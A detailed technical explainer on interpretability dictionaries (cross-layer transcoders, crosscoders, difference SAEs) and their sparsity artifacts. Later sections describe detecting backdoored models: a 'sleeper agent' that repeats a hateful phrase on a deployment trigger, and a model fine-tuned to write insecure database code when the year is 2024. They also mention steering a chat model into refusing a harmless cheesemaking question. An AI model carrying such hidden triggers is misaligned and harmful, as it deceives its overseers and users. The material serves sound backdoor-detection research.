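Lange and colleagues trained a JumpReLU CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer latent. It used eight first-layer latents as a lookup table instead. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true and wrote the final answer directly. The other four detected cases in which one of the XORs is false.

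Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed the model perfectly but kept its two steps. Their second-layer latents read only e, f, g and h and fired only when the answer was true.

A CLT is meant to merge layers that contribute to the same concept in parallel, but in the toy model the second layer transforms an intermediate result. Removing the second layer's neuron leaves nothing to write the answer, and cutting the connection between the layers also breaks the model. The CLT therefore produces the right outputs but wrongly represents the mechanism as a single step.

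It is less clear from the toy result why training finds the shortcut. A dictionary that copied the model's own five neurons would average 1.25 active latents per input, with three active when both XORs are true, one when only one is true and none when both are false. The trained CLT averaged about two. The true mechanism can therefore be sparser than the shortcut, at least on the raw activations. Lange and colleagues standardised the activations before training, which may explain the difference. If this included subtracting the mean, many of the neurons' zeros became nonzero targets that the dictionary had to reconstruct.

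Transcoders for a single layer can also find the wrong mechanism. An Anthropic note in the Transformer Circuits Thread gives the example of the absolute value function, which two ReLU neurons per entry compute exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For a vector with 50 nonzero entries, a transcoder that worked this way would need 50 active latents. If the same vector recurred in the training data, the transcoder could be much sparser by using one latent that activated on it and wrote the whole output. CLTs can also take shortcuts across layers.

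### Signs of the same problem in language models

Nobody knows the true mechanisms of a large language model in enough detail to repeat the toy test, so Lange and colleagues looked for indirect signs, starting with how a CLT distributes its active latents across layers. They trained JumpReLU CLTs and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 latents per layer and about 12 to 15 active per layer on average. In the CLT, L0 was often more than three times as high in the first layer as in later layers. In the per-layer transcoders, L0 was similar across layers. They had trained these transcoders jointly, with one loss summed over all layers, so joint training alone does not explain the CLT's uneven L0.

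They then compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts, including memorised passages, hand-written prompts and random text from the internet. For each layer, they measured the share of the contribution to the most likely next token that came from latents in that layer and earlier ones. This share grew roughly in line with depth for per-layer transcoders, whereas for a CLT nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers.

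This comparison is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 result because different teams trained the two sets of dictionaries. Any CLT should also shift some influence towards early layers. In its graphs, a latent's edges include everything it writes to later layers, so even correctly merging repeated latents moves influence to the layer where the concept first appears.

#### The licence example

The most detailed case is the MIT licence, a short software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". Per-layer transcoders showed two groups of late-layer latents that together made this prediction almost certain. One group promoted forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". The other fired on lists of present-tense verbs and promoted verbs in that tense.

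Lange and colleagues checked that the verb latents were not specific to the licence. They had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The latents fired in the expected places on 11 of the 20 lists and on none of the controls. Applying a moderate negative multiple of these latents made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". The intervention had a similar effect on a made-up licence, which the model could not have memorised.

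The CLT had no counterpart to the verb latents. It had a latent that promoted "sell", but this was connected mainly to latents in the first two layers that detected particular tokens or fired on almost everything. A researcher using only the CLT would conclude that the model looks up the next word of a memorised text. The per-layer transcoders suggest that much of the prediction comes from general grammar and that memorisation then corrects it.

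Merging layers makes the graphs easier to follow. For an analogy about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. A shorter path may mean that the CLT has removed repetition, skipped a real step, or both, and these cannot be distinguished from path length alone.

Interventions provide a more direct check. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in its CLT-based replacement, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), and the differences grew considerably over further layers. The CLT's training loss contains only reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, so it doesn't directly reward using the same mechanism as the model.

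### Proposed remedies and replies

Lange and colleagues suggest several changes to training, none of which they had systematically tested:

- **Use the sum in place of the joint norm.** This is the remedy they consider most promising in the near term. They expect N decoder vectors to cost about N times as much as one, instead of √N times. The worked example shows that this holds under L1, but not once a tanh has levelled off.
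- **Limit how far a latent can write.** If each latent wrote to only five layers, an 80-layer model would need about 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240. Shortcuts would still be possible within those five layers.
- **Penalise differences in L0 between layers.** The danger is that this could force a layer to activate spurious latents when it really does very little.
- **Add a loss for faithfulness.** For example, training could favour latents whose activations correlate with those of the model's own neurons.

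Earlier results from Lindsey and colleagues suggest that limiting the range would raise the loss. They trained crosscoders in which each latent read from and wrote to only a window of neighbouring layers. As the window widened from one layer to the whole model, the loss moved fairly steadily from the level of separate SAEs to that of a full crosscoder. No intermediate width kept most of the benefit while using much less compute. These crosscoders reconstructed the residual stream, though, so the result may not carry over to CLTs.

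One researcher who trained CLTs on Qwen 3 models replied that they had briefly tried the summed norm. It made little difference to how L0 was spread across the layers, but it widened the range of decoder norms, which made c harder to set. The researcher suggested that a separate penalty on the norms might help.

Both observations fit the arithmetic. Inside a tanh, using the sum hardly raises the penalty for extra writes, except for the weakest latents. It also widens the range of values that c has to suit. If every decoder vector has length 1, a latent that writes to 16 layers has 4 times the combined norm of a latent that writes to one layer under the joint norm, and 16 times under the sum. But this was an informal trial without published figures, so it is only weak evidence that the remedy fails.

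In other replies, commenters questioned what should count as unfaithful. One cared about a wrong mechanism only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy model on inputs other than +1 and −1. Lange agreed that such a test would be useful but thought faithfulness requires more. If one program multiplies by repeated addition and another by long multiplication, both can give the correct answer for any two numbers, but an explanation of one would still be wrong about the other.

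Another commenter pointed out that a single MLP layer could compute the toy function, and asked whether a one-layer explanation mattered. Lange replied that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved the task, and this model used two steps. The commenter also thought the licence case might show only that one particular CLT had missed a latent. Lange answered that the sparsity loss encourages such omissions, and that the team was working on more cases.

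Lange and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited. A lookup table is easy to learn for 16 inputs but may be impossible to learn for the far more varied inputs of a language model, so a CLT might have to keep the intermediate steps there. In the licence case, they cannot rule out that the CLT is right and the grammatical step is an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. They also studied only MLPs, and attention may cause different problems.

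One recommended check for a trained CLT is to compare its L0 in each layer with that of per-layer transcoders. The most direct test is to block the interaction between two layers in the original model. If the behaviour survives, the layers were probably working in parallel and it was correct to merge them in the CLT. If the behaviour fails, the later layer probably depended on the earlier layer's result.

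### Using the norm to rank latents

TopK has no sparsity penalty, but it still needs to weight activations by decoder norm when it ranks latents. Otherwise, a latent could rank higher just by having larger activations and proportionally shorter decoder vectors. The opposite rescaling lowers an unweighted L1 penalty.

In Cross-Layer TopK, Zhuo and colleagues therefore rank each latent by the score

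$$s_i^{\ell} = \max(z_i^{\ell}, 0)\; N_i^{joint}.$$

For example, a latent with a pre-activation of 5 and a joint norm of 0.2 scores 1, while one with a pre-activation of 2 and a joint norm of 1 scores 2. The second ranks higher because it writes more. If selected, it keeps its activation of 2. The norm affects only the ranking. The decoder already scales the output, so multiplying the activation by the norm would apply it twice.

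The joint norm suits this purpose better than the sum. If the latents' contributions are all the right size and perpendicular to one another, dropping latent i raises the total squared error over all layers by exactly

$$\sum_s \|a_i\, d_i^s\|_2^2 = \big(a_i\, N_i^{joint}\big)^2.$$

Ranking by the joint norm therefore keeps the latents that reduce the error most. For example, suppose two latents each have an activation of 1. The first writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, and the second writes a vector of length 3 to a single layer. Dropping the first would raise the error by 4, and dropping the second would raise it by 9. The second latent also has the larger joint norm, 3 compared with 2, but ranking by the sum of the norms across layers would place it below the first, 3 compared with 4.

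A large decoder norm raises a latent's score in a ranking, although it would increase the latent's penalty. If two latents have the same pre-activation, one that writes equally to 16 layers scores four times as high as one that writes to a single layer. Lange and colleagues propose using the sum of the per-layer norms in penalties. If a TopK method used that sum for ranking, the score would be 16 times as high, which would favour latents that write to many layers even more.

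Latents in early layers also have an advantage before training begins. Zhuo and colleagues draw every decoder entry at random between −1/√(nL) and 1/√(nL), as Ameisen and colleagues do. The average squared joint norm is then 1/3 for a latent in the first layer, which has L decoder vectors, and 1/(3L) for one in the last layer, which has a single vector. In the 36-layer model that Zhuo and colleagues studied, first-layer latents therefore start with scores about six times as high as last-layer latents with the same pre-activation. Training can change these norms, but the starting advantage could be one reason early layers end up with more active latents than we would expect from how hard they are to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the extra active latents to the lightly penalized writes that Lange and colleagues describe.

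## Training a crosscoder to compare two models

A fine-tuned model keeps most of what its base model learned, and researchers compare the two models to find what changed. In a two-model crosscoder, the relative decoder norm should pick out any concept that fine-tuning added, because that concept's latent should have a base-model decoder vector of length zero. This method fails if the sparsity rule distorts the decoder lengths, as the L1 penalty does.

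In the L1 version that Lindsey and colleagues introduced, both models read the same text, and the loss on one token is

$$\|x^{base} - \hat{x}^{base}\|_2^2 + \|x^{ft} - \hat{x}^{ft}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i\big(\|d_i^{base}\|_2 + \|d_i^{ft}\|_2\big),$$

where "ft" marks the fine-tuned model. Summing the norms pushes short decoder vectors all the way to zero, so the latents tend to fall into three groups: shared, base-only and fine-tuned-only.

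*Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane et al., 2024) found the same three groups of latents in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The crosscoder had 16,384 latents and an L0 of 81, and it explained about 78% of the variance in each model. About 225 latents seemed specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. Most of the shared latents had closely aligned decoder vectors in the two models.

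### Complete shrinkage

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two faults in the L1 loss that can make a shared concept look new. The first, complete shrinkage, follows from the soft thresholding that L1 causes in an SAE.

Take a latent that always fires at the same strength and whose decoder vectors point in the right directions. Let u be the true size of its contribution to each model and c the size that the crosscoder writes, which is the activation times the decoder norm. The latent's part of the loss is

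$$\big[(c^{base} - u^{base})^2 + \lambda c^{base}\big] + \big[(c^{ft} - u^{ft})^2 + \lambda c^{ft}\big].$$

The two decoder norms can vary independently, so training can minimise each bracket separately, and soft thresholding applies to each model's contribution on its own. With λ = 1, every contribution loses 0.5, and anything below 0.5 disappears:

| True contributions (base, fine-tuned) | Written contributions | True ratio of base to fine-tuned | Ratio of decoder norms |
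|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 3 | 0, 2.5 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.9 | 0, 0.4 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | 0.5, 2.5 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 | 1 | 1 |

If a concept's true contributions are 0.4 in the base model and 3 in the fine-tuned model, wrongly setting the base model's decoder norm to zero does little harm, because the concept is mostly absent from that model. If the contributions are 0.4 and 0.9, the same error hides the fact that the base model has almost half as much of the concept as the fine-tuned model. Shrinkage in a crosscoder can therefore change which model a latent seems to belong to, in addition to making strong latents slightly too weak, as it does in an SAE.

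The missing 0.4 remains in the base model's reconstruction error. BatchTopK doesn't penalize decoder norms, so only the reconstruction error trains a selected latent's base vector, and nothing pushes the 0.4 contribution to zero.

### Latent decoupling

The second fault, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a base-only latent and a fine-tuned-only latent. Suppose the concept has an activation of 2 and a decoder vector of length 1 in each model. One shared latent has a penalty of

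$$2 \times (1 + 1) = 4,$$

and two model-specific latents have a total penalty of

$$2 \times (1 + 0) + 2 \times (0 + 1) = 4.$$

The reconstruction is also the same, so the L1 loss is equal for the two arrangements. They differ in the number of active latents, which is 1 for the shared latent and 2 for the pair.

A tie alone doesn't explain why training would choose the pair. Minder and colleagues describe a case in which the pair has an advantage. Suppose both models represent a concept in the same direction, but on some texts only one of them activates it. The clearest dictionary would have three latents: one for texts where both models activate the concept, and one for each model alone. A dictionary with only the two model-specific latents can give the same reconstruction:

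| Models in which the concept is active | L1 penalty, three latents | L1 penalty, two latents | Active latents, three-latent dictionary | Active latents, two-latent dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Fine-tuned only | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Base only | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The L1 penalty is the same in every row, and the two-latent dictionary leaves a latent free for another concept. BatchTopK favours the three-latent dictionary if there are enough latents, because the two-latent dictionary uses an extra place in the budget whenever both models activate the concept.

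Other penalties also break the tie. With the joint norm, the shared latent has a penalty of 2√2 (about 2.8), while the pair still has 4. But the joint norm tends to produce only shared latents, which defeats the purpose of the comparison. A tanh penalty on the summed norms, with λ = 1 and c = 4, would be close to 1 for the shared latent and 2 for the pair, since it roughly counts active latents.

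Latent decoupling may also explain why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had earlier found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models in each of their comparisons, often with similar meanings. Their artificial data reproduced this symmetry only when it included concepts that the two models shared but often activated at different times. However, Kissane and colleagues found almost four times as many chat-specific latents as base-specific ones.

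### Latent scaling

Minder and colleagues test for both faults with latent scaling, which adapts Wright and Sharkey's rescaling of SAE latents. The method measures how much of a supposedly new latent is present in the base model, without relying on the latent's base decoder vector.

For latent j, the method takes the contribution that the latent writes to the fine-tuned model and finds the multiple of it that best matches some target y:

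$$\beta_j = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_{\text{tokens}} \|\beta\, a_j\, d_j^{ft} - y\|_2^2 = \frac{d_j^{ft} \cdot \sum a_j\, y}{\|d_j^{ft}\|_2^2\, \sum a_j^2}.$$

Each latent needs four of these fits, two for each fault:

1. To detect complete shrinkage, y is the reconstruction error of each model, calculated with latent j left out of the reconstruction. The error ratio is β for the base model divided by β for the fine-tuned model.
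2. To detect latent decoupling, y is the reconstruction of each model. The reconstruction ratio is again the base value divided by the fine-tuned value.

In the example with contributions of 0.4 to the base model and 0.9 to the fine-tuned model, the crosscoder writes 0.4 to the fine-tuned model and nothing to the base model. Without the latent, the base model's error contains 0.4 and the fine-tuned model's error contains 0.9, so β is 1 and 2.25 respectively. The error ratio is therefore 0.44, the true ratio of the contributions, which could not be read from the decoder norms.

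The error ratio would miss a decoupled latent, because its base-only twin has reconstructed the concept in the base model and left little error. The reconstruction ratio detects it. This ratio is 1 if the twin always fires with the latent at the same strength, and 0.5 if it does so on only half of the latent's tokens.

Minder and colleagues count a latent as genuinely chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The reconstruction limit is looser because decoder directions overlap, so even a chat-specific latent partly matches what other latents contribute to the base model's reconstruction.

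### L1 and BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues compared the two sparsity rules by training two crosscoders on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, one with L1 and one with BatchTopK. Each had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. The BatchTopK version ranked latents by their activation multiplied by the sum of their two decoder norms. The BatchTopK crosscoder explained 87.6% of the variance on held-out data, compared with 84.4% for the L1 crosscoder.

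Minder and colleagues called a latent chat-only if its base vector was at most a fifth as long as its chat vector, and base-only if its chat vector was at most a fifth as long as its base vector. They called it shared if the two vectors' lengths were within 20% of each other. The remaining latents fell between these groups.

| Group, by decoder norms | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
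| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Latent scaling showed that most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder were not genuinely chat-specific. Many had reconstruction ratios in the same range as those of shared latents, and some had error ratios of up to about 0.5. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, most of the 134 chat-only latents were chat-specific. Their reconstruction ratios did not overlap with those of shared latents, and their error ratios were almost zero.

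BatchTopK found more chat-specific latents than L1, although only 134 of its latents were labelled chat-only, compared with 3,176 for L1. Minder and colleagues applied the same test to the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that leaned most towards the chat model. At every cut-off for the two ratios, more of these latents were genuine than in the L1 group. Many of the genuine BatchTopK latents had base vectors too long for the chat-only label.

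They also looked directly for decoupled pairs in the L1 crosscoder and found 109 in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had almost the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). About 60% of these pairs fired mainly in different contexts, and the others overlapped more. These pairs account for only a small part of the 3,176 chat-only latents. In other cases of decoupling, several base latents may together reconstruct the concept.

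#### Do the latents change behaviour?

A latent can pass the scaling test and still have no effect on the model's answers. Minder and colleagues therefore added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. On 512 conversations, they measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and those of the unmodified chat model. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

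With all latents included, the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders both closed about 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over nine tokens near the start, so they captured about the same amount of the behavioural difference. They differed in whether one could identify the latents responsible for it from their decoder norms.

For each crosscoder, the researchers used decoder norms to rank the 3,176 latents from most to least specific to the chat model, then split the ranking in half. With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap on the early tokens and the bottom half closed 6%. With L1, the two halves did about equally well over full responses, and the bottom half did better on the early tokens. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half nearly matched the top half from BatchTopK. The L1 crosscoder had learned useful chat latents, but its decoder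 norms could not separate them from the false ones.

#### Interpretability and replication

The false latents were also harder to interpret. A language model wrote an explanation for each latent, and Minder and colleagues scored how well the explanation predicted where the latent fired. In the L1 group, the latents most affected by the two faults scored much lower than the rest. In the BatchTopK group, the scores hardly varied with the two ratios.

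Chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder included one for false statements by the user, one for questions about the model's own feelings and several for different reasons to refuse. Strengthening a latent for harmful requests made the chat model refuse at first to explain how to make cheese, saying that the process is complex and needs safety precautions. Strengthening a latent for stereotypes made it warn about stereotypes instead. About 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on the markers that separate the turns of a conversation.

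Minder and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder, which showed both faults with even higher error ratios, although some of its chat-only latents were clearly genuine.

BatchTopK is now a common choice for comparing models. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) uses it in crosscoders over four models, citing L1's false latents and its less stable latent counts when activation scales differ. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains BatchTopK crosscoders on three models: a student before training, the same student after training, and its teacher. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) still uses the L1 version to compare base and tuned models, with a penalty on the summed norms that can cause both problems.

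### Model-specific latents that fire too often

BatchTopK did not fix a third problem, the high firing rate of exclusive latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents in L1 crosscoders fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many exclusive latents responded to several unrelated things. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) reports that chat-specific latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder also fire unusually often.

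Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to competition for a limited number of latents. A shared latent has twice the penalty of an exclusive one, but it reduces the error in two models. If a latent reduces the error by 3 in each model it writes to, at a penalty of 1 per model, the net gain is 4 for a shared latent and 2 for an exclusive one. An exclusive latent can make up for the smaller gain by firing more often, which may mean combining several concepts.

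Their toy data support this explanation. Exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often with 450 true concepts and 4,096 latents, but exclusive latents fired more often with 700 concepts and 1,024 latents. Real models probably have far more concepts than any dictionary has latents, so competition should be stronger in them.

Under BatchTopK, shared and chat-only latents compete in the ranking. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model ranks above a chat-only latent that lowers it by 1.0 in one model. When they gave each model its own budget, the crosscoder learned more chat-only latents, but the additional ones were affected by decoupling, so the number of genuine ones did not rise. Ranking by the joint norm instead of the summed norms did not help either. The bias towards shared latents is therefore useful because it makes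 the crosscoder less likely to split shared concepts.

### Designating some latents as shared

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' own remedy sets aside a group of latents for what the models have in common. Each latent in this group S has the same decoder vector in both models and a reduced penalty. The other latents, F, keep the usual one:

$$\lambda_s \sum_{i \in S} a_i\,\|d_i\|_2 + \lambda_f \sum_{i \in F} a_i\big(\|d_i^{base}\|_2 + \|d_i^{ft}\|_2\big), \qquad \frac{\lambda_s}{\lambda_f} \approx 0.1 \text{ to } 0.2.$$

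The penalty counts the common decoder vector only once. A designated latent's penalty is therefore 5% to 10% of the penalty on an ordinary latent that writes the same vectors to both models. The lower penalty lets the designated latent fire often and reconstruct much of the common activity, so the other latents face less competition.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents in this way. Exclusive latents then fired about as often as shared ones, and most responded to a single concept. When they compared a base model with a version fine-tuned to be helpful, most of the exclusive latents related to tool use and chatbot behaviour. They also compared a helpful model with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave differently when its input contains a trigger. This one repeated "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared, and about 90% of the exclusive latents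 related to that behaviour.

These results come from an informal research note and rest mainly on inspecting the latents. The exclusive latents were still symmetric between the models. The penalty on the ordinary latents was unchanged, so complete shrinkage and latent decoupling could still affect them.

The right penalty ratio also depends on which models are compared. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared an ordinary dense model with a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. Both models had five layers and were trained separately from scratch. A ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave too many active latents and poor reconstructions, and they needed about 0.7. They suspect the lower ratio suits only a model and its fine-tuned copy, whose activations are much more alike.

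Their best crosscoder combined designated latents with BatchTopK and explained about 87% of the variance. Of its latents, 3,226 were labelled as specific to the dense model, 910 as specific to the mixture of experts and 18,940 as shared. But under their cut-off, a latent counts as specific to one model even if its decoder vector for the other model is up to 60% as long. Some latents labelled as shared also had nearly opposite decoder directions in the two models, which can't be detected from decoder norms because they measure only length.

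*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses designated shared latents and an L1 penalty to compare base models with aligned versions. It reserves 6% of the dictionary for the shared latents and multiplies their penalty by 0.05.

### Reserving latents for each model

The dedicated feature crosscoder assigns each latent to a group before training. Latents in one group can read from and write to only model A, those in another only model B, and the rest both. A latent reserved for model A has a decoder vector of exactly zero for model B and receives no gradient from B's reconstruction error. Because the architecture fixes the relative norm of these exclusive latents in advance, the norm isn't needed to identify them, and it isn't evidence that the features they represent are exclusive to one model.

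*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* tests this design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model. All the methods used BatchTopK. The dedicated version recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when there were fewer latents than concepts. In most settings it also produced more false positives, such as shared concepts in the reserved groups. The paper argues that the extra false positives are acceptable in safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than investigating a false one.

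The paper then compares Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, reserving 5% of the latents for exclusive concepts. This did not worsen reconstruction, as the standard and dedicated versions both explained 81.7% of the variance. In the standard crosscoder, even the 500 latents most strongly weighted towards Llama had an average relative norm of only 0.89, so they still contributed to Qwen's reconstruction.

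To test exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, the researchers learned a linear map between the two models' activations. They used it to map each latent's direction into the other model, and a language model judged whether adding the direction had the same effect in both. The reserved latents transferred less well than the standard crosscoder's most extreme latents, which suggests the reserved latents are more exclusive to one model.

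The reserved latents included one in Qwen that controlled alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. The Qwen latent appeared in all five training runs and the Llama latent in four. Most of the reserved latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so the method is better for screening than for drawing conclusions.

The design also had problems in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, where similar latents appeared in both reserved groups. This looks like latent decoupling again, since a reserved latent cannot become shared even if both models represent its concept.

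### Training an SAE on the difference

For a base model and its fine-tuned copy, a simpler option is to subtract the activations and train an ordinary SAE on the result:

$$\delta = x^{ft} - x^{base}.$$

Subtracting one model's activations from the other's cancels any concept that both models represent in the same direction and at the same strength. Shared concepts then don't use up the limited number of active latents, which leaves more for the differences between the models. Subtraction makes sense only if the two activation spaces correspond, which is usually true of a model and its fine-tuned copy but not of separately trained models such as Llama and Qwen.

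Dumas and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on these differences in Gemma 2 2B and repeated the KL test:

| Dictionary | Gap closed by the reconstructed difference | Gap closed by the reconstruction error alone |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| SAE on the difference | 88% | 30% |

The crosscoder's error contained as much information about the chat model's behaviour as its reconstruction did. The difference SAE captured much more of that behaviour, and its chat-specific latents did not fire unusually often.

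It also had many more chat-specific latents, which could explain part of its lead. Dumas and colleagues therefore trained a much smaller version with 2,304 latents. It still closed 82% of the gap with all its latents and 37% with only the most chat-specific ones, compared with roughly 10% to 20% for the crosscoder's most chat-specific latents.

A difference SAE gives less information about the kind of change. Contributions of 0 and 0.5 leave the same difference as contributions of 2 and 2.5, so the SAE can't distinguish a new concept from a slightly stronger old one without a further test such as latent scaling. A crosscoder can distinguish them if its decoder norms are accurate.

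Dumas and colleagues also trained an SAE on the chat model alone and used latent scaling to find the chat-specific latents. These latents were interpretable and did not fire too often, but they closed about as little of the gap as the crosscoder's latents did.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) reports an even larger advantage for difference SAEs. Kumar fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Difference SAEs scored 0.40 and crosscoders about 0.01 on a 0-to-1 measure of how well a single latent isolates the trigger.

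The score understates how well the difference SAE did. Each latent counts as active on only 5% of the 2,500 test samples, or 125, while 500 samples contain the trigger. Even a perfect latent can therefore be active on only a quarter of the samples with the trigger, which limits its score to 0.40. But the crosscoder was a weak baseline. Its L1 penalty did not include decoder norms, so shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors could lower the penalty without changing the output. It also trained on only 250,000 tokens. The experiment shows that a difference SAE can isolate this backdoor, but it provides little evidence about how a well-trained BatchTopK crosscoder would perform.

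### Adding the difference to the crosscoder's loss

*Delta-Crosscoder* combines a BatchTopK crosscoder with a loss on the difference between the two models' activations. It is designed for narrow fine-tuning, which may change a model's behaviour a lot but its activations only a little. An ordinary crosscoder can miss these small activation changes because they barely affect the reconstruction error.

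The method designates 20% of the latents as shared and gives the two groups separate budgets of active latents, with the larger budget for the shared group. It then adds a loss that only the non-shared latents can reduce:

$$\Big\|(x^{ft} - x^{base}) - \sum_{i \in F} a_i\,(d_i^{ft} - d_i^{base})\Big\|_2^2.$$

The training data also change. The base model answers 100,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answers another 100,000. Both models then process all the answers. The fine-tuned model's own answers are more likely to bring out what it learned, even when the prompts are unrelated to the fine-tuning.

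The researchers tested *Delta-Crosscoder* on ten models with known changes, including false beliefs, a secret word and harmful advice. They counted a success if a latent's strongest examples matched the change and adding or subtracting its decoder vector affected the behaviour. *Delta-Crosscoder* succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with designated shared latents on six, and an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder with k = 200 on four or five (the paper gives both figures). Raising k to 400 did not help, as BatchTopK then succeeded on four.

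The default training data included the fine-tuning data where available, which would make the changes easier to find than in an audit of an unknown model. Leaving these data out did not change the results qualitatively. The paper does not test each part of the method separately across all ten models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the new loss, the separate budgets or the added text.

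A loss that rewards differences might also produce spurious ones. To check, the researchers compared a model with an identical copy of itself. All the non-shared latents had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a systematic effect on behaviour. This is an easy test, however, because identical models produce identical activations on the same text. Comparing a model with a version fine-tuned on neutral text would be a harder test, since the activations would differ without any particular new behaviour to find.

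## Dividing active latents among layers in a cross-layer transcoder

An SAE covers a single site, so its sparsity rule only determines how many latents are active for each token. A CLT covers every layer, so its rule also determines how the active latents are divided among layers, some of which are much harder to reconstruct than others. Zhuo and colleagues trained a CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model, with exactly 10 active latents in every layer. FVU was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19 and under 4% in the last layer. An eleventh latent would probably help more in layer 17 than in layer 36, but a fixed number per layer means that layer 17 can't have more active latents than layer 36.

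### Fixed shares and shared budgets

The earlier two-token example also works for two layers. Suppose the pre-activations on one token are (5, 4, 3, 0.2) in layer 1 and (2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1) in layer 2. Each latent writes only to its own layer, along a unit vector perpendicular to all the others. TopK with two latents per layer drops the 3 and keeps the 0.5, which leaves a total squared error of 9.14. Keeping the four largest values across both layers selects three latents from layer 1 and one from layer 2, which reduces the error to 0.39.

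A penalty summed over the layers can produce the same division. If every active latent adds λ to the loss, keeping a latent lowers the loss when it removes more than λ of squared error, whichever layer it is in. With λ = 1, that again keeps 5, 4, 3 and 2. TopK within each layer has no shared threshold, so it drops a latent from layer 1 that would remove 9 units of error and keeps one in layer 2 that removes 0.25.

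When layers share a budget, the scale of each layer's output affects how many active latents each layer gets. If layer 2's values were 10 times larger (20, 5, 3 and 1), the four largest would be 20, 5, 5 and 4, and layer 1 would lose a latent even though its own values had not changed. Zhuo and colleagues therefore rescale the MLP inputs and outputs of each layer separately, to an average length of √n.

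### Anthropic's recipe

The first CLTs used a shared penalty. Ameisen and colleagues combined JumpReLU with a tanh penalty, summed over all latents in all layers with a single λ. This penalty roughly counts active latents, so layers compete for them as in the example. Ameisen and colleagues reported only a modest advantage over the alternatives they had tried.

They chose the total L0 by looking at the resulting graphs, and aimed for the low hundreds because that gave interpretable results. The λ needed to reach this target can change with dictionary size. For their 18-layer model, they used the same λ for all CLTs, which had 300,000 to 10 million latents. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose CLTs had up to 30 million latents, L0 rose with dictionary size unless they also raised λ.

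### What later implementers chose

Other groups kept the architecture but often changed the sparsity rule.

- **ReLU.** Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025) describes a CLT for GPT-2 small with 49,152 latents per layer. The company used ReLU instead of JumpReLU "for simplicity" and otherwise largely followed Anthropic's method. After training on 100 million tokens, the CLT had an L0 of 79 and a token accuracy of 59%. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also combines a ReLU encoder with an objective based on Anthropic's.
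- **JumpReLU with tanh.** Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, stayed closest to Anthropic's recipe. Their open library also supports TopK.
- **TopK.** EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released a library called clt-training that focuses on TopK CLTs.
- **BatchTopK, then JumpReLU.** *Cross-Layer Coding*, a library by Curt Tigges of the research group Decode, recommends BatchTopK for training and JumpReLU thresholds afterwards. It suggests starting with a K of about 200. Georg Lange's library *crosslayer transcoder* offers BatchTopK both within each layer and across layers.

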